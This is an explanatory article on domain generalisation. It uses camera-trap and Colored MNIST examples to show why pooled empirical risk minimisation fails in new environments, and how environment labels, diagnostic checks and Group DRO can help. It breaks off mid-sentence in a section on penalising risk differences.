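# Training models that must work in new environments: why pooled training fails and how environment labels help

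## Environments, risk and the kinds of shift

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, and use machine-learning models to sort the photos by species. They train a model on labelled photos from some sites, then run it on photos from new sites. Illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequency of each animal vary from camera to camera, according to *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying such differences. Models trained on one set of cameras tend to do worse on another.

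Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on labelled data from several sources, then using it to predict on data from a source that was absent from training. The sources can be hospitals or product reviewers as well as cameras. The default approach pools all the training data, ignores where each example came from and minimises the average loss. Many proposed alternatives use each example's source to try to do better.

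### Environments and risk

An environment, often called a domain, is a source of data with its own distribution over inputs and labels, such as one camera site, one hospital or one annotator. Here $x$ is the input (a photo), $y$ is its label (a species) and $P_e(x, y)$ is the joint distribution in environment $e$, the probability of drawing photo $x$ together with label $y$ there. This distribution includes both how the photos look and the mix of animals in them, so two identical cameras pointed at different water holes are two environments.

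A predictor $f$ turns an input into a predicted label, and a loss function $\ell$ scores the prediction against the true label. The risk of $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly, because all anyone has of $P_e$ is a sample. Pooled training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, therefore picks the predictor with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples, whichever environment they came from:

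$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This formula weights each environment by the number of examples it supplies. In the camera-trap data of Koh and colleagues, the number of photos per site ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194, so the largest site counts as much as about 44 sites of median size. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the loss within each environment and then across environments, so every environment counts equally. Both versions are called ERM.

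The case for pooling assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, describe this assumption as the foundation of much of supervised learning. If it holds, the average training loss of a given predictor estimates its risk on the test data. It fails at a new camera site, because the training photos come from a mixture of the old sites and the new photos do not. The average loss then estimates risk on that mixture, and collecting more photos at the old sites makes the estimate more precise without turning it into an estimate of risk at the new site.

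The common practice of shuffling data before splitting it can hide the problem. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of MNIST, a popular dataset of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike but discards information about what stays stable from one writer to the next. If camera-trap photos are shuffled this way, pictures of the same clearing end up in both sets. The test then measures in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on new examples from the training environments. The ecologist needs out-of-distribution accuracy, which has to be measured on sites left out of training entirely.

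### Low average risk or low worst-case risk

There are two standard ways to say what a good predictor for unseen environments would be. One treats environments as random draws from some distribution $Q$ over environments and asks for low expected risk on the next draw:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\big[R_e(f)\big]$$

The other fixes a set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ of environments that might occur and asks for low risk in the worst of them:

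$$\min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e(f)$$

These goals can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The error rates below, for four imaginary camera sites, combine two cases from *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025).

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
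| Model B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Someone who wants to sort as many photos correctly as possible across a large network would choose model B, but the ranger at site 4 would not. If the sites were hospitals, patients at the fourth hospital would not choose it either.

Real measurements are rarely this clear-cut. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) compared models at 48 camera sites absent from training. Pooled training had a mean risk of 1.31 and a risk of 5.25 at its worst site. The paper's method, which minimises a chosen quantile of the risks across environments, had a mean of 1.05 and a worst of 5.45 when set to the 75th percentile. It therefore did better on average and slightly worse at the worst site, but the worst-site difference comes from a single site for each model, and three other settings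 of the method beat pooled training on both figures.

Eastwood and colleagues think that neither average nor worst-case performance is a good training goal, because a model with a good average can do badly in a large share of environments, and training for the worst case tends to produce overly cautious models that guard against events unlikely in practice. They therefore use a quantile of the error across environments. Dwork and colleagues propose a similar compromise, requiring the error to be below some threshold in all but a small fraction of environments. With the threshold at 0.3, model A passes at every site and model B fails at one site in four.

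The choice of goal also determines what we must assume about the training data. For the average goal, the training environments must be a fair sample from $Q$. A couple of hundred camera sites might qualify. Several widely used benchmarks have only three or four environments. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) rejects the assumption as pointless in that setting, since so few environments can hardly represent any distribution, and treats the problem as a worst-case one. The number of environments matters here, because another ten thousand slides from the same three hospitals would reveal almost nothing about how a fourth might differ. The worst-case goal does not require $Q$, but someone has to decide which environments belong in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, because the data cannot determine that.

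### What changes from one environment to another

The joint distribution factors in two ways, and the usual names for kinds of shift come from asking which factor changes:

$$P_e(x,y) = P_e(x)\,P_e(y\mid x) = P_e(y)\,P_e(x\mid y)$$

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, hospitals stain tissue slides differently, which changes how a slide looks but not whether it contains a tumour. Koh and colleagues trained a pooled model to detect tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue from three Dutch hospitals. It was right on 93.2% of other patches from the same slides, but on only 70.3% of patches from another hospital, which they had chosen because its patches looked the most distinctive. Half the patches in every split contained tumour, so a change in how common tumours were cannot explain the drop. Earlier work on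 similar data suggests that staining is the main difference between hospitals, although their patients may differ too. Under pure covariate shift, a single classifier is best at every hospital, but data from three hospitals may not be enough to find it.

Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the inputs that go with a given label keep the same distribution. Camera sites show something close to it, because each has its habitual animals and its own share of empty frames. The effect on predictions is easy to underrate. Suppose a blurred photo is three times as likely to arise from an ocelot as from a grey fox. At a site where the two animals are equally common, the probability that it shows an ocelot is 0.75. Where foxes are nine times as common as ocelots, it is

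$$\frac{3 \times 0.1}{3 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9} = 0.25$$

and the best guess is now a fox, from exactly the same pixels. On a sharp photo that leaves no doubt about the species, the frequencies make no difference.

Posterior drift is a shift in which $P_e(y\mid x)$ differs enough between environments to change the best classifier. The survey by Liu and colleagues uses the name concept shift for any change in this conditional distribution. Label shift can cause posterior drift when inputs are ambiguous, as with the blurred photo. It also arises when people apply labels differently. A triggered camera takes a burst of frames. Koh and colleagues report that some ecologists label every frame in the burst with the animal that triggered it, even if the frame is dark or empty, while others try to label frame by frame. They treat this as label noise. But if each ecologist labels the photos from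 particular sites, the correct label for the same empty frame is "ocelot" at one site and "empty" at another, so no classifier that sees only the photo can be right at both. Zhu and colleagues study the problem mainly in language data, where disagreement is common. For example, when five annotators rated one sentence about old people's appearance, two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. They argue that in most of the standard image benchmarks, one classifier can work for every environment.

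A real camera site usually differs from the others in several of these ways at once. Distinguishing them still helps when choosing a method, because looking for one classifier to use everywhere suits the stained slides but cannot resolve the disagreement between the ecologists.

### New environments, and known ones in new proportions

So far the test environment has been one that the model never met in training. A different problem arises when the test data come from familiar environments in unfamiliar proportions. Koh and colleagues put both in one notation, with the training and test distributions as weighted mixtures of environments:

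$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_e q_e^{\text{train}} P_e \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_e q_e^{\text{test}} P_e$$

In domain generalisation, no test environment appears in training. In subpopulation shift, every test environment also appears in training, and only the environments' weights change.

Subpopulation shift is the easier of the two to reason about. The risk on the test mixture is $\sum_e q_e^{\text{test}} R_e(f)$, a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest $R_e(f)$. A model with low risk in every known environment therefore has low risk under any new proportions, and one can check this with held-out data from those environments. There is no such bound for an environment that has no training data.

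This is why people usually judge subpopulation shift by the worst group. In one *WILDS* dataset, a model must classify online comments as toxic or harmless. Each of the dataset's 16 overlapping groups combines a mention of one of eight demographic identities with whether the comment is toxic. A pooled model was right on 92.2% of comments overall but only 56.0% in its worst group. Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally often during training lowered overall accuracy to 89.8% and raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. This is the same reversal as in the table above, and it is large enough to matter.

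Some tasks combine the two problems. In another of the datasets, the task is to identify how a building or piece of land is used from a satellite image. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, so the test years never appear in training. The world regions do appear in training, but Africa supplies far fewer images than the Americas. One model reached 55.3% accuracy on test images from the Americas and 32.8% on those from Africa.

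### What the learner has to work with

In domain generalisation the training set consists of triples $(x_i, y_i, e_i)$ of an input, its label and an environment label recording where the example came from. Environment labels are often available without extra work, since a hospital knows which slides are its own. They are harder to get when the environments are demographic groups and only some users have given their details. The learner has no labels from the test environment. It may know which new camera took a test image, but an identifier that never occurred in training doesn't help by itself.

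In domain adaptation, the learner also has unlabelled inputs from the test environment during training, and sometimes a few labelled ones. For example, a reserve whose new camera has been running for a month has many photos but nobody to label them. The photos show the background and the light and give some indication of which animals pass by, so the learner can fit a model to that site. Training a separate model for each site may be impractical when there are hundreds. Koh and colleagues describe test-time adaptation, a related method that takes less compute, in which an already trained model adjusts itself to a small batch of unlabelled data.

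The border between domain adaptation and domain generalisation is not quite fixed. Zhu and colleagues distinguish them by goal. Domain adaptation aims for low risk in one specific test environment, while domain generalisation aims for low expected risk in a new random one. Under their definition, a domain-generalisation model may still use side information about the test environment when it predicts, including a sample of unlabelled inputs from that environment. They note that the first formulation of domain generalisation, in 2011, used such information, and that most later research dropped it and predicts from $x$ alone.

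Training on labelled data from many environments cannot guarantee good performance in a new one, whatever the training method, without some restriction on how environments may differ. For any two-class task, suppose the possible environments include an environment $e$ and a second one with the same inputs but every label reversed. A predictor that is wrong on a fraction $r$ of cases in $e$ is wrong on a fraction $1-r$ in the second. One of these error rates is at least 0.5, so no predictor has a lower worst-case error than random guessing.

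Every worst-case method therefore rules something out, at least implicitly. Dwork and colleagues rule out very little, assuming only that some predictor in the class they consider has reasonably low error, say 0.3, in every environment. Even this excludes the twins, whose two errors must add up to 1. Arjovsky and colleagues let the inputs change in almost any way, and even imagine an environment where somebody has switched off the Sun, but in their worked example they hold fixed the mechanism that produces the label, apart from a bounded amount of noise. Methods that search for invariant features, those whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, work only if such features exist and the training environments differ enough to expose the features that are not invariant.

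## Finding out why pooled training fails in a new environment

Colored MNIST is an artificial task with known probabilities, so anyone can work out what pooled training should learn and compare that with what a network does learn. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from the MNIST digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They then coloured each image red or green to match its final label, but used the wrong colour with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Shape is therefore an invariant feature and colour is a spurious one.

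| Agreement with the label | Training environment A | Training environment B | A and B pooled | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

### What pooled training learns from coloured digits

When shape and colour suggest the same label, following either gives the same prediction. When they conflict, colour is right more often in the pooled training data. Colour is right and shape wrong on 0.85 × 0.25 = 21% of the images, while shape is right and colour wrong on 0.15 × 0.75 = 11%. The most accurate rule on the pooled data is therefore to follow colour on every image. That rule scores 85% in training but 10% at test, while following shape scores 75% in both.

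Reweighting the two training environments would not change this. In any mixture of them, colour agrees with the label on at least 80% of images, and shape on only 75%.

A real network comes close to the calculation. Over ten runs, the pooled network of Arjovsky and colleagues averaged 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% at test. The first figure is above the 85% that the best rule can reach on fresh images, probably because the network memorised some of the flipped labels. The second is above 10%, so shape must have had some influence. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.0% at test, which shows that it can learn the shapes when colour is not there to compete with them. (A penalty for using features whose relation to the label varies brought the coloured version to 66.9%.)

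More data of the same kind cannot fix this, because the colour rule has the lowest risk on the pooled distribution. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* by training pooled models on 1,000 to 60,000 coloured digits. They also built a second version of the task with covariate shift, where they flipped no labels and shape always gives the right answer. To make colour spurious, they coloured the digits at random and then discarded some based on whether colour and label matched, so that colour agrees with the label on 90%, 80% and 10% of images, as in the original. The table gives the pooled model's error in the test environment.

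| Training examples | Original task | Version in which shape gives the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0% | 47.3% |
| 5,000 | 75.2% | 23.9% |
| 10,000 | 74.7% | 15.8% |
| 30,000 | 69.9% | 9.9% |
| 60,000 | 72.0% | 8.2% |

In the original task, sixty times as much data lowers the error by only six points, leaving it far above the 25% error of a model that follows shape. In the second version, more data lowers the error from near chance to about 8%. Colour is equally well correlated with the label in both versions, so the strength of the correlation cannot explain the difference. In the original, colour helps predict the label even when the shape is known, because it carries information about which labels were flipped. In the second version, shape alone determines the label, so using colour doesn't improve the predictions of a model with enough data.

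### Failing although the invariant feature is perfect

The 47.3% error at 1,000 examples still needs explaining, since it is barely better than chance even though shape determines the label there. The error is high partly because 1,000 digits are too few to learn the shapes well. But pooled models also rely on spurious features in tasks where the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly and is easy to use. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur looked for the reasons in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, mostly by studying linear classifiers on tasks made as easy as possible.

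Suppose a model must tell ocelots ($y=+1$) from grey foxes ($y=-1$) using a shape score $x_{\text{inv}}$, whose sign always gives the species, and the background $x_{\text{sp}}$, which is $+1$ for forest and $-1$ for open ground. In the training photos, most ocelots stand in forest and most foxes stand on open ground. Photos with these pairings form the majority, and photos of ocelots on open ground or foxes in forest form the minority.

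A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and predicts the species from the sign of the sum. Many such classifiers can label every training photo correctly. The max-margin classifier is the one whose weights have the smallest Euclidean norm among those that score every training example at least 1 away from zero on the correct side. It matters because, under some conditions, gradient descent on the usual logistic loss approaches this classifier if training continues indefinitely on linearly separable data.

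If every photo has a shape score of exactly $+1$ or $-1$, the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Any weight on the background would increase the margin for the majority but reduce it for the minority, and the shape weight would have to grow to compensate. This holds even if the minority is one photo in a thousand, because the margin depends on which points are present, not on how many copies of each there are. So a strong correlation alone is not enough to make this classifier fail.

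Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to growing numbers of MNIST digits, with no spurious feature added, and found that the required norm grew with the size of the dataset. They saw the same with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They do not prove why this happens but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples. Classifying a small minority group by shape alone therefore requires a smaller norm than classifying the whole dataset that way. They call this difference in norms geometric skew.

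A small example shows how the gap leads to a bad classifier. Say the majority includes a half-hidden animal with a shape score of only 0.2 on the correct side, while the few minority photos are all clear, with scores of 1. A classifier that uses shape alone needs a weight of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. But weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on background also give every photo a margin of at least 1:

$$1.67 \times 0.2 + 0.67 \approx 1 \qquad\qquad 1.67 \times 1 - 0.67 = 1$$

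The norm of this second solution is about 1.8 instead of 5, so it is the max-margin classifier. At a new site where ocelots walk on open ground, it gives a half-hidden ocelot a score of 1.67 × 0.2 − 0.67 = −0.33 and classifies it as a fox. It makes the same mistake with every ocelot there whose shape score is below 0.4, even though the sign of the shape score always identifies the animal correctly.

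Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into bounds on the spurious weight. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the norm needed to classify all the training data by the invariant features alone, and $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ the norm needed for just the minority. On their easy tasks, and leaving out some small correction terms,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{min}}\|} - 1$$

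As the minority shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the norms goes to 0 and $w_{\text{sp}}$ rises to about 1. Reversing the background then lowers a margin of about 1 by about 2, which changes the prediction. When the two groups are equally large, the norms are similar and the upper bound forces $w_{\text{sp}}$ towards 0. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and the evidence for deep networks is experimental. The team drew a coloured line on CIFAR-10 photos, with the line's colour matching the class only in training, and the accuracy of a ResNet (a standard image network) fell by at least about 10% at test.

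### Failing because training stops

Gradient descent never runs for ever, and this causes a second problem, statistical skew, which arises even when geometric skew is absent. Go back to the case where all shape scores are $+1$ or $-1$ and the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Let $a$ be the weight on shape, $b$ the weight on background and $p$ the share of photos in the majority. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic one, the average training loss is

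$$L(a,b) = p\,e^{-(a+b)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}$$

Starting from zero, the first step moves $b$ in proportion to $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$, so the classifier picks up the correlation immediately. It then keeps it. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and $b$ settles there, at about 1.1 for $p = 0.9$. Only the growth of $a$ reduces the background's relative influence, and $a$ grows like the logarithm of training time, because the gradients shrink as the loss does. In this example $b/a$ is about 0.17 after 1,000 units of time and still about 0.08 after a million. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the same slow decay, proportional to $1/\ln t$ and slower for larger $p$, holds for their whole class of easy tasks when there is no geometric skew.

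To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of every training image, one with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. Then they repeated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image adds no new point, so the max-margin solution stays the same. Yet on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced one. Camera traps unintentionally create a similar imbalance, because a burst of near-identical frames repeats the same animal against the same background. Removing most of the frames in each burst is an easy precaution.

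### Simple features, and models that the data cannot tell apart

An older explanation is that networks tend to learn simple features over complex ones. If colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, and colour is easier to compute, a network trained by gradient descent tends to use colour. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, believes something like this is probably the main reason large models learn spurious features. For example, recognising the local texture of grass takes less capacity than recognising the overall shape of a cow.

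His argument concerns models with more parameters than training examples. Suppose $y$ is an exact linear function of many invariant inputs, with large coefficients, and another input is roughly $10y$ in the training data. A weight of 0.1 on that extra input predicts $y$ almost perfectly, while the invariant solution needs much larger weights. When there are fewer examples than invariant inputs, many solutions have zero training error, and gradient descent converges to one with a small norm. That solution relies on the extra input, which may be $-10y$ in another environment.

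Arjovsky conjectures this about large models but does not test it on one. The results on skew also show that pooled training can fail without a difference in simplicity between the features. In those tasks, a straight line separates the classes using the invariant feature, and the spurious feature often indicates the wrong class, but the models still use it.

The many zero-error solutions are an instance of underspecification, where several models do equally well on data from the training environments but differ in a new one. If every training ocelot stands in forest and every fox on open ground, a model that uses the animal and one that uses the trees give identical answers on all the photos. Testing on new photos from the same sites cannot separate them either. Even if 5 photos in 1,000 break the pattern, the models' accuracies differ by only half a percentage point, which is easy to miss.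 Training can produce either model, depending on which solutions the algorithm tends to find and sometimes on the random starting weights.

When a problem is underspecified, a learner can choose a better model from among those with equal training loss. In the original Colored MNIST, however, the training data clearly favour the colour rule, by ten percentage points, so a learner has to accept a higher training loss to do well at test.

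A spurious feature can also be a combination of many weak cues, such as the tint of the lens, the hour and the height of the grass. If 100 independent cues each agree with the label on 70% of training photos, none looks alarming alone, but a majority vote among them is right more than 99.99% of the time. Nagarajan and colleagues show that a max-margin classifier will put substantial weight on such a group of cues even if a single invariant feature predicts the label perfectly, and that the cues' combined weight grows at least in proportion to the square root of their number.

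### Failures with other causes

A model can lose accuracy at a new site even if it uses no spurious features. The simplest other explanation is that the new inputs are unlike any in the training data. Suppose an animal is an ocelot whenever some measurement of its shape exceeds −0.5. The training ocelots measure 2 or 3, and the foxes −2 or −3. A max-margin classifier puts its boundary at 0, halfway between the groups. If the ocelots at the new site measure −0.4, it labels them all as foxes. It makes this error using only the invariant feature, because the training data gave no reason to put the boundary anywhere else.

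Accuracy can drop in a new environment simply because a class that was rare in training is more common there, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of foxes and 40% of ocelots because it saw few ocelots in training. Its overall error is 6.75% where one animal in twenty is an ocelot and 22.5% where half are. The remedy is to add ocelot photos or give the existing ones more weight. Which sites the photos come from matters little as long as ocelots look alike across sites.

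Accuracy may also fall because the new images are worse. A dirty lens, for example, removes information, which lowers the accuracy of even the best possible model. But an image fault can reduce accuracy by more than the lost information explains. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 photo, regardless of class, and made the line brighter at test time, as a faulty camera might. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 27%. They attribute this to the line mixing with useful information in the same channel. The classifier learns to use that channel, so changing the line's brightness shifts its score. In another of their experiments, most training photos of cats and dogs were bluish and a few were greenish, with no link between colour and species. Accuracy still fell by at least about 20% when all the test photos were greenish.

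### Checks to run on a failing model

Colored MNIST is useful for testing the checks because we know exactly what a model that predicts from colour, and one that predicts from shape, would score on each check.

| Check | Model that follows colour | Model that follows shape |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on fresh images from environments A and B | 90%, 80% | 75%, 75% |
| Accuracy on A or B when it is left out of training | 90%, 80% | 75%, 75% |
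| Accuracy of guessing A or B from the representation | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions that change when the colour is swapped | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy in the test environment | 10% | 75% |

A good first step is to measure the error separately for each environment, and for each class within it, on examples kept out of training. If the errors per class are the same in the new environment and only the mix of classes has changed, the rare-class explanation is enough. Uneven error rates across the training environments suggest that the model uses something that varies between them, as with the 90% and 80% above, but they can equally mean that some sites have blurrier photos. Similar error rates don't prove that the model will work in a new environment, since a spurious feature may be equally reliable at every training site and fail only at the next one.

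The next check is to train on all environments but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each environment. With hundreds of camera sites, each round can leave out a group of sites. If accuracy is much lower on the left-out sites than on fresh examples from the training sites, the model fails to transfer even among the known environments. A fair comparison needs equal amounts of training data, because leaving out a site also removes its photos. The check can only find changes that already occur between the training environments. On Colored MNIST, the colour model would look like a strong choice because colour predicts well in both A and B, but its accuracy falls from 90% and 80% there to 10% in the new environment.

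A variant is to train one model on each environment and compare their predictions on the same images. Ahuja and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that strong disagreement points to spurious features, provided the environments contain broadly similar inputs. The comparison needs to include probabilities, not just predicted labels. On Colored MNIST, models trained on A and on B would both follow colour and agree on every label. But when shape and colour conflict, the probability that the label follows shape is 0.25 in A and 0.43 in B (and 0.96 in the test environment). Well-calibrated models would show this difference, which is the only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable and which pooling averages away. The models would also disagree if people labelled the photos differently in each environment, or if there were too few examples per environment.

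Another common check is to freeze the network and train a small classifier to predict the environment from the representation. If this works well, the representation contains information about the environment, but the network's final classifier may not use it. The information may also be harmless, since a perfect representation of species would help to identify a site where only ocelots live. For this reason one should run the check separately within each class. If the check fails to predict the environment, the representation may still contain a feature whose relationship to the label changes between environments. On Colored MNIST, red and green are about equally common in both environments, so colour alone doesn't help to predict the environment. A representation with both shape and colour would allow 52.5% accuracy, and adding the true label raises this only to 55%.

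The most direct check is to swap the suspected feature and count how many predictions change, for example by recolouring the digits or by cutting out the animals and pasting them onto empty frames from other sites. Pasting leaves visible edges that could confuse a model, so it helps to paste some animals onto other frames from their own site as a comparison. If predictions change much more often with backgrounds from other sites, the model depends on the background. But the check covers only features that somebody thought of swapping, and changing any one of the 100 weak cues would have almost no effect. A model can also be sensitive to a feature that had no visible link to the label in training, as in the cats and dogs example, so sensitivity alone doesn't establish where the problem came from.

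Two further experiments help to choose a remedy. The first is to train on increasing amounts of the same kind of data and plot the error in the new environment. If the error falls steadily, as in the second version of Colored MNIST, this suggests that the data are merely too few or too skewed. If it stays flat, this suggests that the pooled optimum itself is wrong for the new environment, or that the new inputs lie outside the training data. The second experiment is to repeat training with different random starting weights. If the models perform equally well in the training environments but differ widely in the new one, this suggests underspecification. If they all agree, they may still have learned the same spurious feature.

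If some photos from the new environment can be labelled, training a model on them gives a rough estimate of how hard the environment is, but the estimate can be too optimistic. In the Colored MNIST test environment, such a model would learn to reverse the colour rule and score 90%, although no model that relies on shape alone can exceed 75%. Retraining only the last layer on the new labels takes less compute and tests whether the representation already holds the features the classifier should use.

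### When pooled training is already the best choice

If the test data come from the same mixture of environments as the training data, pooling is the standard solution and environment labels do little for average accuracy. Pooling can also be the best choice for new environments under covariate shift, because a model that has correctly learned the probability of each label given the input can use it in any environment. Arjovsky lists three conditions for pooled training to learn this probability: the environments cover the same range of inputs, the number of examples tends to infinity, and the model's capacity does too. If pooled training fails under covariate shift, at least one of these conditions does not hold.

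Ahuja and colleagues give a version for finite data. Suppose training chooses from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of predictors that includes the ideal one, and the loss never exceeds $L$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, pooled training comes within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk on the training mixture if the number of examples is greater than

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

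Halving $\nu$ takes four times as many examples. The bound applies to risk on the training mixture. It guarantees that training finds the ideal predictor, which also performs well in other environments, only when $\nu$ is smaller than the gap in risk between any two candidates. In an underspecified problem that gap is close to zero, so training needs an enormous number of examples. Arjovsky suspects that some realistic problems, where unusual kinds of input become rarer and rarer, would need exponentially many examples.

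Many image datasets are plausibly close to covariate shift, because people produced the labels by looking at the images, and they would still label an ocelot as an ocelot if it were on sand. This assumption is much less safe when the label comes from somewhere else. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of using an X-ray image to predict the result of the same patient's biopsy. The ecologists who label whole bursts also use information that is not in each photo.

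Pooling has a separate justification when the goal is low average risk and the old and new environments are independent draws from one distribution. According to Arjovsky, someone who knows nothing else about how the environments differ can then do essentially no better than pooling, at least when the sample of environments is large. This argument does not cover Colored MNIST, because no sampling scheme would lead someone who had seen only environments where color matches the label 90% and 80% of the time to expect one where it matches 10% of the time.

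## Weighting environments by their losses

Pooled training gives the most weight to the camera sites with the most photos. The simplest use of environment labels is to remove this imbalance by picking an environment uniformly at random and then drawing a photo from it. This does not help on Colored MNIST, but a learner can also weight groups smaller than a whole environment and make the weights depend on the model's losses.

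### Sampling environments and groups equally

Even when every site has equal weight, the background can still predict the species. This happens if, for example, one site is a forest with mostly ocelots and another is open ground with mostly foxes. Sampling each combination of site and species, which researchers usually call a group, equally often removes this link because ocelots and foxes are then equally common at every site. The method needs examples of every combination, so it cannot fix a site where only ocelots live.

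Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, distinguish three ways to balance classes, which also work for groups. Upsampling draws examples from small groups more often. Upweighting multiplies the loss on those examples by a constant, which has the same effect on average. Subsetting discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest.

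Subsetting and upsampling can differ a lot in practice. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photos of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. Subsetting would keep 224 of these 4,795 images. Upsampling keeps them all but shows the model each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land, which makes those 56 images easy to memorise.

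### Group DRO

Equal weights do not produce equal losses, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, moves weight towards whichever environments or groups currently have the highest loss. Its objective is the worst-case goal, restricted to the training environments:

$$\min_f \max_e R_e(f) \;=\; \min_f \max_q \sum_e q_e R_e(f)$$

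The weights $q_e$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest risk.

Training alternates between the weights and the model. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues multiplies each weight by an exponential of the loss and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$q_e \;\leftarrow\; \frac{q_e \exp(\eta R_e)}{\sum_{e'} q_{e'} \exp(\eta R_{e'})}$$

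The model then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the environment weights change. Here is one update for three environments with equal starting weights and $\eta = 1$.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Multiplier, exp(loss) | 1.22 | 1.65 | 3.00 |
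| New weight | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

If the losses stayed the same, environment 3 would have 94% of the weight after five updates. Normally its loss falls as training concentrates on it, and the weight moves to other environments. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each step, was unstable. They measured their own algorithm as taking less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

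The same weights come out of a smooth version of the objective, which Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, write for $k$ environments as

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_e e^{\lambda R_e(f)}\Big)$$

Its gradient weights each environment in proportion to $e^{\lambda R_e}$, so $\lambda = 1$ gives the last row of the table. For these three losses, whose mean is 0.6, the expression is 0.67 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.99 at $\lambda = 10$, and it approaches the maximum of 1.1 as $\lambda$ grows. A practitioner who finds the worst case too cautious can therefore choose a $\lambda$ that gives an objective between the mean and the maximum loss.

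Sagawa and colleagues prove that good fixed weights exist when the loss is convex, but finding them requires solving the worst-case problem anyway, so using them does not avoid the alternation. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. In a counterexample with two data points and one parameter, the Group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any fixed weighting leads to a loss of 1.0 on one of the points.

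Group DRO protects against any mixture of the training environments, but the test environment in Colored MNIST is not such a mixture. Even in the worst training environment, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and shape only 75%, so a model trained with worst-case weighting still relies on colour. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) measured 22.3% test accuracy for group DRO and 17.1% for pooled training.

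Finer groups would solve the problem if someone had recorded the colour of each digit. Sampling the four combinations of colour and label equally would then make colour useless for predicting the label. But this requires knowing in advance which feature is spurious, and the environment labels A and B do not identify it.

### Penalising differences in risk

Krueger and colleagues get past this limit by allowing negative weights. On Colored MNIST, the two training environments differ only in how often colour agrees with the label. A combination with weight 8 on environment B and −7 on environment A has an agreement rate of

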